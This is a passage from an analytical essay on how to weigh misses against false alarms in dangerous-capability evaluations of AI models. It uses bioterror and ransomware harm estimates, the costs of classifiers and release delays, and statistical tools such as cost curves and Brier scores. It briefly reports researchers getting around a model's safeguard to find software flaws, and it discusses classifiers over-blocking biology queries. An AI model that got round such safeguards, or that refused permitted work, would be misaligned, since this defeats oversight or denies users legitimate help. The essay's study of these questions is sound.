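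The survey sets only a minimum for the size of the harm, 100,000 deaths per epidemic. At that minimum, an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk comes to 1,200 expected deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which raises the result to 30,000 a year.

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, considers a narrower danger, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus. The model combines six quantities:

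- the number of people with relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would get through the rest of the plan without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

In the first scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and also helps them write a satisfactory attack plan. The number of people who could carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

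Converting deaths into dollars requires a value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average. Righetti uses this value, as does the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, the 12,000 extra deaths cost about $100 billion a year, not counting illness or economic disruption. In a second scenario, AI or other technology also helps discover a new virus comparable to COVID-19, and the extra cost is about $440 billion a year.

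Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters reviewed these estimates. For the first scenario, their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, about half of Righetti's increase. They had read a draft of the report, which may have pulled their numbers towards Righetti's. Their typical range for expected deaths also spanned a factor of a thousand. Doubling the value of a statistical life only doubles the cost of a miss, so the choice of official value matters much less than the estimate of deaths.

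### Estimates for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. They assume that, without AI, ten criminal groups each attempt 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives a total cost of $102 million a year.

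They then estimated how much AI would change each number, depending on the hardest tasks it could do on two cybersecurity benchmarks. They consulted nine human experts about ransomware against smaller businesses, and for all nine models they prompted language models to answer as experts would. The simulated experts' most likely figure for this kind of ransomware was $196 million a year if AI could do every task on both benchmarks, $94 million more than without AI. This is the lowest of the main estimates here and is probably too low. The human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, some more than ten times as large.

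In two other models, large-company ransomware and espionage by the most capable states, the simulated experts estimated lower expected harm with current AI than without it. If that were right, a miss would have a negative cost. Murray and colleagues suspect this result is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates and so cut off the largest losses. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

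Both sets of estimates describe what happens when AI in general reaches a certain level of capability. The first model to reach it may cause most of the added harm. If five equally capable models are already available without safeguards, a miss on the sixth adds very little harm.

### Why the worst cases dominate

According to figures Righetti cites, biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, or about one death every five years. Righetti's baseline estimate, which assumes no further help from AI, is 2,000 expected deaths a year, roughly ten thousand times that rate. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from an epidemic that has never happened, so nobody can check the estimate by counting past attacks.

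Expected cost is an average, and for losses like these the average is much higher than a typical value. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is a median, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, the mean is about 58,000. About half of that mean comes from the most pessimistic 5% of the possibilities. The same correction raises the baseline from 2,000 to 8,000, so the extra cost of a miss in the first scenario rises from $100 billion to more than $400 billion a year. A developer that puts medians into the expected-cost formula would set r at about a quarter of its correct value.

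The human experts' estimates for ransomware are skewed in the same way, with a mean higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues doubt that experts can account for extreme losses intuitively, and recommend modelling those losses separately. They add that some decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. That probability can be useful alongside the mean, but it can't replace the mean in the expected-cost formula.

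### What goes into the cost of a false alarm

The cost of a false alarm is the cost of the unnecessary measures the developer takes in response. If those measures include safeguards, the safeguards' errors add to the cost. For example, a classifier that screens users' requests will block some harmless ones.

The computing cost of such classifiers has fallen quickly. According to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, its first "constitutional classifiers" raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about one query in 260. The next version adds only about 1% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that describes it, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or one query in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate for harmless queries would be even lower.

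Broader safeguards block much more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones, and it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% because a session can contain many requests.

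The cost also falls unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. Someone who used Fable 5 to edit contracts might never set off a classifier, while a biologist would have done so constantly, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. If the new classifier is right to let those requests through, at most about 15% of the original biology alarms were correct. Even after the update, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, since it still blocked topics such as virology and toxicology.

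Anthropic accepted these false alarms because making the safeguards more precise first would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months".

A developer can also restrict access instead of delaying a release. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users but held back full API access, which would have let customers automate its use at scale (Fortune, 2026). It reserved the riskiest cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same abilities can greatly speed up finding and fixing flaws. Vetting preserves some of this benefit, but not for a small software project whose maintainers never apply for access.

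Forgone benefits are the hardest part to estimate and could be the largest. Anthropic reports that its protein designers did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Suppose that releasing a harmless model two months late also delayed a drug by two months, and that the drug would save 10,000 lives a year. About 1,700 people would die, at a cost of almost $15 billion by the same value of a statistical life. A drug takes years to reach patients, so losing two months' use of a model would probably delay it by less than two months. But a calculation that counts deaths from misuse should also count deaths from delay.

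### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Because of its hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and it is hard to tell whether they were right.

The journalist Tom Quinn reported that in early tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview significantly better than earlier models but could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the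 trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so the alarm about its ability to exploit flaws had a real basis.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in their software than the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It said the model's practical advantage might mostly be that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

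Whether Anthropic needed to restrict Mythos Preview depends on how many attacks would have followed an open release in April, which nobody can observe. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and that its release led to no catastrophe. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend, and that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

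The release of Fable 5 on June 9 doesn't settle the question either. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic released it with safeguards, and by then the organisations in Project Glasswing had had two months to repair their software. If no disaster followed, the model might have been harmless or the precautions might have worked. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about Mythos Preview in April, put himself at "50/50" on the title question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

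The cost of false alarms is hard to learn from experience. Investigators may eventually discover a miss by tracing an attack to the model, but a false alarm leaves no such evidence. People who distrust the developer can count every month without an attack as evidence that the alarm was false, while the developer can count it as a success.

Although nobody can repeat April without the restriction, a narrower claim can sometimes be checked. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got around a safeguard and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that exploited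 a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and the 19-day suspension looks like a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the other models and the details of the test could repeat it.

### Two sets of inputs, two cost ratios

Published figures for false alarms are mostly percentages and periods of time, so converting them into dollars requires assuming a value for the model. Suppose a model provides $10 billion of benefits a year and costs $5 billion a year to run. Both numbers are invented, but multiplying them by the same factor does not change how far apart the low and high cost ratios are.

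One expensive precaution is to delay a harmless model by nine weeks, the time between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5. This costs about $1.7 billion in lost benefits. A cheap precaution is to run a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs and wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests. Over a year, this costs $50 million in computing and $5 million in lost benefits. The table shows the cost of a miss over one year divided by the cost of each precaution.

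| Added harm from a miss | r if a false alarm means a nine-week delay | r if a false alarm means a cheap classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Ransomware against smaller businesses: $94 million** | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| **Engineered virus, first scenario: $100 billion** | 58 | 1,800 |
| **Engineered virus, second scenario: $440 billion** | 255 | 8,000 |

The lowest ratio is about 0.05 and the highest is 8,000, so they are just over five orders of magnitude apart. Differences in the harm account for almost four of these, and the choice of precaution accounts for the rest. If the model were worth ten times as much and cost ten times as much to run, every ratio in the table would be a tenth as large, but the lowest and highest would still be the same number of orders of magnitude apart.

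In the earlier example with two screens and a base rate of 10%, a developer with the lowest ratio should release every model without restriction, and one with the highest should flag every model. The published inputs therefore can't determine a single r for dangerous capabilities in general.

A developer can narrow the range by specifying which capability and which precaution it means. For the first virus scenario and a nine-week delay, Righetti's range of $10 billion to $1 trillion gives an r between about 6 and 580. That range spans two orders of magnitude instead of five, but many decisions would still depend on where r falls within it.

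The table also shows that the same danger can justify one precaution and not another. In the first virus scenario, a delay is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1.7%, while the classifier is worthwhile above about 0.06%. A developer with weak evidence of danger could therefore reasonably add a classifier and still release on time. The 0.06% threshold assumes that the classifier prevents all the harm. If it prevented 90%, the threshold would rise only slightly, but a developer with strong evidence of danger would have to worry about the remaining 10%.

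These ratios omit some of the costs of both errors. Each row covers one kind of attack, but a model that helps with ransomware would probably help with other crimes too, so the cost of a miss should be higher. The false-alarm costs leave out staff time and any medical research that a broad biology block would prevent. For Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which left fewer people for those teams' work.

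### Who pays

All the ratios above add up costs no matter who bears them. In practice, the developer pays only some of them.

| | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Lawsuits, lost customers, stricter regulation | Lost sales, computing, staff time |
| **Users** | Attacks on their own systems | Refused requests, weaker answers, waiting |
| **The public** | Deaths, illness, disrupted services | Later medicines, software flaws that stay open longer |
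| **People in other countries** | The same harms, often with weaker health systems and defences | The same losses, and sometimes exclusion from access altogether |

The developer's own cost ratio depends on its share of each cost:

Developer's r = society's r × (developer's share of the cost of a miss / developer's share of the cost of a false alarm)

In the first virus scenario with a nine-week delay, society's r is 58. Courts can't collect more from a developer than it has, so suppose the developer would pay 1% of the cost of an epidemic, or $1 billion, and 30% of the cost of a delay. Its own r is then 58 × (0.01/0.30), or about 1.9. By the 1/(1 + r) rule, society would want the developer to hold back any model with more than a 1.7% probability of being dangerous, but the developer would do best for itself by releasing models with a probability of up to 34%.

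Competition can widen this difference. If customers switch to a rival's model during a delay, the developer loses their payments, but the customers still get most of the benefit. The developer's loss could exceed society's, which would make the denominator of the last fraction in the formula greater than 1.

A developer may also raise too many false alarms from society's point of view when others bear much of the cost, especially if it expects a publicised disaster to ruin it. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5, biologists bore much of the cost, while the company could still sell the model to everyone else. Billing can shift more of the cost onto users. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has answered, so a researcher can pay for a harmless request that was blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt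 coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-alarm rates are among the lowest in this category.

National governments don't bear all the costs either. An epidemic would spread beyond the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If deaths were spread evenly worldwide and the US government counted only those of its own residents, it would count about 4% of them. It could also ignore much of the cost of a restriction on foreigners, such as the one it placed on Fable 5. So whoever sets the cost ratio also has to decide whose losses to count.

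## How to report results when the costs are disputed

A developer can publish an evaluation before anyone has settled how bad a miss is or whose losses count. The developer can show how the best decision changes with the cost ratio and let readers apply their own ratio.

### Publishing the break-even ratio

The simplest method is to publish the break-even cost ratio, which is 7.5 for screens A and B on the 100 reference models. If the developer expects a different base rate in use, it can calculate the break-even ratio from the error rates:

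Break-even r = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (difference in false-alarm rates / difference in miss rates)

Readers then only have to judge whether a miss is more or less than 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is much easier than defending an exact figure. Someone who puts this ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 70 disagree a great deal about AI risk, but at a base rate of 10% they should both use A, because it has the lowest expected cost for any ratio from 7.5 up to 72.

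*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) quotes the statisticians Adams and Hand, who argue that a summary that averages over all possible ratios is "worthless" if people know which side of the crossing point the true ratio is on. In medicine, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) similarly recommends using a test that does best at every reasonable ratio, whatever the patient prefers. If the best option changes within the reasonable range, Vickers and colleagues would typically conclude that the test has no proven benefit, or is useful only for people with certain preferences.

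The developer should also publish how quickly the difference grows as r changes. For A and B, the cost of choosing the wrong screen rises by two false alarms per 100 models for each 1 that r moves away from 7.5. Using B instead of A wastes the equivalent of one false alarm per 100 models if r is 8, and 85 if r is 50. A disagreement over whether r is 7 or 8 therefore matters little, because the wrong screen would waste only about one false alarm per 100 models at either value.

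The disputed range is often too wide for this to settle the choice. In the first virus scenario, with a nine-week delay as the false alarm, r could be anywhere from about 6 to 580. That range includes the break-even ratio between B and A, as well as the break-even ratio of 72 between A and flagging everything. The two ratios still narrow the dispute, because few people whose estimate of r falls in the range would choose B. The remaining question is whether r is above 72.

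The break-even ratio is also only as reliable as the counts behind it. Both screens tested the same models, so their errors may be correlated. Drummond and Holte warn against judging the difference in such cases by whether two separate confidence intervals overlap. They resample the test cases many times and recalculate the difference each time. Suppose A's one miss was also one of B's three. The screens then disagree about only two dangerous models, and A was right about both. Even if the screens were equally sensitive, A would be right in both disagreements a quarter of the time. If A is not actually more sensitive than B, B costs less at every r, so there is no break-even ratio.

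### Cost curves and decision curves

A graph can show several options at once, and how far apart they are. On the horizontal axis of a cost curve, Drummond and Holte combine the cost ratio and the base rate:

x = (r × base rate) / (r × base rate + 1 − base rate)

At 0 on the horizontal axis only false alarms matter, and at 1 only misses do. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. A screen that gives yes-or-no verdicts appears as a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. Screen A's line falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while screen B's rises from 0.03 to 0.30. They cross at about 0.46, which corresponds to an r of about 7.65 if the base rate is 10%.

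Two diagonals complete the graph. The line for flagging nothing rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. Readers find their own position on the horizontal axis and look for the lowest line above it. If that line is one of the diagonals, no screen on the graph is worth using at that position. This is easy to miss in a table of results. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of learning methods on sonar data, which used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, always giving the same answer had a lower expected cost than any of the classifiers.

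Medical researchers more often draw decision curves. These plot net benefit against the threshold probability, 1/(1 + r), above which a doctor would intervene. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a yes-or-no test can go on the same graph if the researcher treats a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0.

In an invented example by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised result on a blood test have high-grade prostate cancer, and a statistical model estimates each man's risk. The model has the highest net benefit at thresholds above 2% or 3%. Below that, giving every man a biopsy is slightly better. Vickers and colleagues think such a low threshold would be hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, though it might be plausible for a skin biopsy. They plot thresholds only up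 to 20%, because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The model is therefore the best choice at nearly all reasonable thresholds.

The table gives some points on both kinds of curve for the two screens, per 100 models at a base rate of 10%. Costs are in false alarms, without the rescaling used on a cost curve, and net benefits are in dangerous models caught.

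| r | Threshold probability | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of flagging everything | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 16.7% | 23 | 18 | 90 | 5.4 | 6.4 | −8.0 |
| **7.5** | 11.8% | 25.5 | 25.5 | 90 | 6.6 | 6.6 | −2.0 |
| **20** | 4.8% | 38 | 63 | 90 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| **50** | 2.0% | 68 | 153 | 90 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
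| **100** | 1.0% | 118 | 303 | 90 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 |

Within a row, the two measures always rank the options in the same order. Across rows they can disagree, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. Going down the table, A seems to get worse by expected cost and better by net benefit, although its error rates never change. This happens because the cost column fixes the cost of a false alarm and raises the cost of a miss, while the net benefit column fixes the value of catching a dangerous model and lowers the cost of a false alarm.

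### One score for many cost ratios

Readers who want a single score that covers many cost ratios can use the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a model is dangerous and the truth, which counts as 1 for a dangerous model and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better. If an evaluation gives a dangerous model a 70% probability of being dangerous, the squared difference for that model is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

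*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* explains how the Brier score relates to costs, which statisticians have known since the 1960s. Users with different cost ratios can act on the same probabilities, each raising an alarm when the probability exceeds their own threshold of 1/(1 + r). The Brier score is the average cost of their errors across all possible cost ratios, if the costs of a miss and a false alarm always add up to 2 and every threshold from 0 to 1 gets equal weight. The paper calls this cost "regret", meaning the excess over perfect prediction.

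Equal weight on every threshold is a strange choice for dangerous capabilities. It puts half the weight on ratios of miss cost to false-alarm cost below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% on ratios above 99. In simulated data from the same paper, where 20% of cases are positive, a highly sensitive test has a Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for never raising an alarm. Lower scores are better, so by this measure it is better to ignore the test. Yet for someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensitive test has the highest net benefit of the eight options compared, and never raising an alarm has the lowest.

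The paper therefore proposes a version that averages only over a plausible interval of thresholds, from a to b:

Average cost = (mean of (y − clipped p)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²) / (b − a)

Here p is the stated probability that a model is dangerous, and y is 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. Clipping replaces any value below a with a, and any value above b with b. If the cost ratio r is between 5 and 50, a is about 2% and b is about 17%. Probabilities of 40% and 90% then count as the same, because a developer with any ratio in that range would raise an alarm at either. A developer would release a dangerous model with a stated probability of 8% only if r were below 11.5, so the model adds to the cost only for those ratios. In the simulated data, with thresholds between 5% and 20%, the sensitive test ranks first under this version of the score and never raising an alarm ranks last.

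The ranking can change with real data too. Doctors often recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, but proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to r values of about 59 and 32. The paper compares four models that predict this risk. One, trained for a 2% threshold, has the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. But its average cost over thresholds from 1.66% to 3% is about 18% lower than theirs.

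Few researchers use either version. The paper's survey used a language model, with human spot checks, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with two-way classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy, which gives the two errors equal cost and so assumes an r of 1. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC, a ranking measure. Fewer than 15% reported a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

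### Why these scores need probabilities

Averaging over thresholds only helps if users can act on different thresholds. Dangerous-capability evaluations often end in a verdict, such as that a model has reached a capability threshold, and the verdict is the same however cautious the reader is. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, prove that if a classifier's verdicts don't change with the costs, the same uniform average equals the ordinary error rate. Averaging then brings back the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. On the 100 reference models, A makes 19 errors and B makes 6, so B has the better score.

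Even when classifiers report probabilities, which one performs better can depend on how users turn those probabilities into decisions. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) gives an example that compares a simple statistical classifier with a decision tree over a uniform range of costs. The statistical classifier ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were poor. If users set the threshold to match their costs, the decision tree has the lower average cost, 0.231 against 0.328. If they instead adjust the share of cases they flag, the statistical classifier has the lower average cost, 0.188 against 0.248.

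Inaccurate probabilities can do harm. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves a model's AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve that shows how much net benefit a model would gain if its probabilities were corrected.

A developer would struggle to check such probabilities for AI models. Suppose an evaluation gave each of 100 reference models a 2% probability of being dangerous. Even if 2% were right, there would be a 13% chance that none of them was dangerous, and a real developer has far fewer reference models. For now, break-even ratios and cost curves for yes-or-no screens are more practical than Brier scores.

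### Choosing when the range contains a break-even ratio

If r could be anything from 5 to 50, neither A nor B is best throughout, but the developer still has to choose. One approach is minimax regret. Regret here means how much more an option costs than the best available option at the same ratio, not how much more it costs than perfect prediction. The developer finds each option's worst regret over the range and picks the option whose worst regret is smallest. The worst regret always falls at one end of the range, so it is enough to check the two ends. With a base rate of 10%, the regrets in false alarms per 100 models are:

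| Option | Regret if r is 5 | Regret if r is 50 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen A** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Screen B** | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| **Flag everything** | 72 | 22 | 72 |
| **Flag nothing** | 32 | 432 | 432 |

The developer should pick A. At worst, A costs the equivalent of five unnecessary false alarms per 100 models, while B could cost 85.

Another approach is to assign probabilities to the ratios and minimise the average cost. This is easy for yes-or-no screens, because the average cost equals the cost at the average ratio. If every r from 5 to 50 is equally likely, the average ratio is 27.5, so the average cost is 45.5 for A and 85.5 for B. When there are only two screens and all ratios in the range are equally likely, this approach always chooses the same screen as minimax regret, because both choices depend on whether the midpoint of the range is above or below the break-even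 ratio.

But there is more than one way to treat all ratios equally. Someone might consider a ratio between 5 and 10 as likely as one between 10 and 20, which spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of r and gives an average of 19.5. The restricted Brier score spreads the weight evenly over thresholds, which leads to the same choice as an r of 9.7. All three figures are above 7.5, so A is the better screen. For a range of 1 to 20, the three figures are 10.5, 6.3 and 2.7, so A is better under the first weighting and B under the other two.

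The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of weights. Suppose one expert puts r at 2, another puts it at 50, and the developer gives them equal weight. If the cost of a false alarm is fixed at 1, a miss costs 26 on average, and A is better. If the cost of a miss is fixed at 1, a false alarm costs 1/2 or 1/50, which averages 0.26. A miss is then about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better. Decision curves fix the cost of a miss and Brier scores fix the sum of the two costs, so Millard and colleagues warn against averaging either without checking that its assumption fits the decision. Minimax regret can also depend on the unit, since the developer could measure regret in misses instead of false alarms. With a range of 5 to 50, A is better in either unit.

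A sensible approach is to report results in units of whichever cost people agree about. If they accept an estimate of what a delay costs but disagree about the harm from an engineered virus, the unit should be the cost of a false alarm. The unit should be the cost of a miss if they agree about the harm from the virus but not about the value of earlier medicines.

The developer could also avoid cost ratios by setting a maximum miss rate and choosing the screen with the fewest false alarms among those that meet it. This reverses the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which Drummond and Holte describe. That rule from statistical testing caps the false-alarm rate and then maximises recall. Going by the observed rates, only A meets a maximum of 10%. Both screens meet a maximum of 30%, so the developer would use B. Neither meets a maximum of 5%, so the only option left would be to flag everything.

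Regulators may like a rule that a screen must miss at most 10% of dangerous models, because it needs neither a cost ratio nor a base rate and developers can test whether they meet it. To show with 95% confidence that a screen meets the rule, a developer would need to test it on 29 dangerous reference models with no misses. Screen A, with one miss in ten, falls far short of that standard.

Ignoring the base rate is also the rule's main fault. With a maximum miss rate of 10%, the developer uses A whether one model in ten is dangerous or one in a thousand. But the cost ratios at which A has the lowest expected cost are 111 times as high in the second case. A fixed maximum miss rate therefore implies a cost ratio that changes with the base rate, much as a fixed beta does.

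### Problems with using a range

Choosing the range is a value judgement. With a range of 1 to 10 instead of 5 to 50, A's worst regret is 13 and B's is 5, so minimax regret favours B. A developer that preferred B could get this result by leaving out the people most worried about misses, then present it as neutral. Someone who preferred A could do the same by adding one very high ratio.

Fixing the range of thresholds before seeing the results makes it harder to choose one that favors the model. Vickers and colleagues describe researchers who find the thresholds at which their model performs best and then recommend those thresholds to patients. They suggest starting instead from a concrete question, such as how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one high-grade cancer. A developer could ask people how many harmless models they would restrict to stop one dangerous release. It should also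 show results outside the chosen range, so that readers who reject the range can find the result for another ratio. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) fixes thresholds of 5% to 30% for interpretation, or an r of 19 down to 2.3, but plots the curve up to 95%.

The problem is more serious if someone refuses to put an upper limit on the cost of a miss. When the range of r starts at 5, flagging everything has a worst regret of 72, however high the range goes. Screen A's worst regret keeps growing with the top of the range, and once the top passes 144, flagging everything is the better choice under minimax regret. Under a uniform average over r, it is the better choice once the top passes 139. Without an upper limit, it is also impossible to defend any maximum miss rate above zero. The Brier approach avoids this result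 only because it fixes the sum of the two costs, so a miss can never cost more than 2. Drummond and Holte assume that all costs are finite.

The best reply is that r should already include the probability of harm, since a miss only makes a pandemic somewhat more likely. Someone who proposes an r of a million should therefore say how likely they think the catastrophe is and whether they have counted deaths from delay. If r is still enormous, the developer could flag every model without delaying them all, by adding a cheap safeguard to each one. It may also be that neither screen is accurate enough to justify a release.

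Finally, decision makers may want one number instead of a curve. Even specialists find these graphs difficult. Vickers and colleagues mention presenters who admitted they didn't understand the decision curve they had just shown, and a respected epidemiologist who had met at most a couple of people who could explain one. They suggest relabelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". They also express net benefit as the number of unnecessary procedures avoided. In the prostate example, at a threshold of 10%, using the model is as good as avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. By the same calculation, at an r of 20, using screen A instead of flagging everything is as good as flagging 52 fewer harmless models in every 100 without missing a dangerous one.

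That figure still depends on r, so a decision maker who sees only the 52 is relying on somebody else's cost ratio. Reporting the number of each type of error avoids this. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 study of heart patients, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds alongside its decision curves. In the same format, for every 1,000 models at a base rate of 10%, A would miss 10 dangerous models and wrongly flag 180 harmless ones, while B would miss 30 and wrongly flag 30. A minister or chief executive can then judge, without reading a curve, whether catching 20 more dangerous models is worth restricting 150 more harmless ones.

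## Who should set the cost ratio

A minister who knows how many errors of each type a screen would make still has to decide how bad each type is. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such judgements entirely to policymakers, and most of their arguments apply directly to people who test AI models.

### Can evaluators leave the judgement to others?

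In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements within the research itself. People had already pointed out that scientists make them when choosing what to study, but critics could reply that this choice comes before the research. Rudner's argument was that scientists accept and reject hypotheses on evidence that is never complete, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

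Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that level of certainty was enough. An evaluator who announces that a model has no dangerous capability has likewise decided that the evidence is strong enough.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses have to make value judgements, and concluded that they shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so any single verdict on the batch would be wrong for one of them. If the laboratory always used the stricter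 standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey would have the laboratory report the probability that the batch is safe, and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own costs.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view requires a satisfactory theory of probability, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

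I find Jeffrey's position the more attractive for AI evaluations, because the same result often serves several decisions.

A clean result might justify giving a model to vetted security firms but not publishing its weights. But evaluators can report a probability and leave others to weigh the errors only if estimating that probability doesn't itself require weighing them.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists often can't leave decision-makers to weigh the consequences of error. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas pointed out that scientists also run this risk earlier, when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret them. Decision-makers never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh their consequences.

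Her best example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They fed it to rats for two years and counted the liver tumours in the females. Other pathologists later examined the same slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once at the request of the paper industry. Douglas gives all three counts:

| Rats with liver tumours | Dow, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
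|---|---|---|---|
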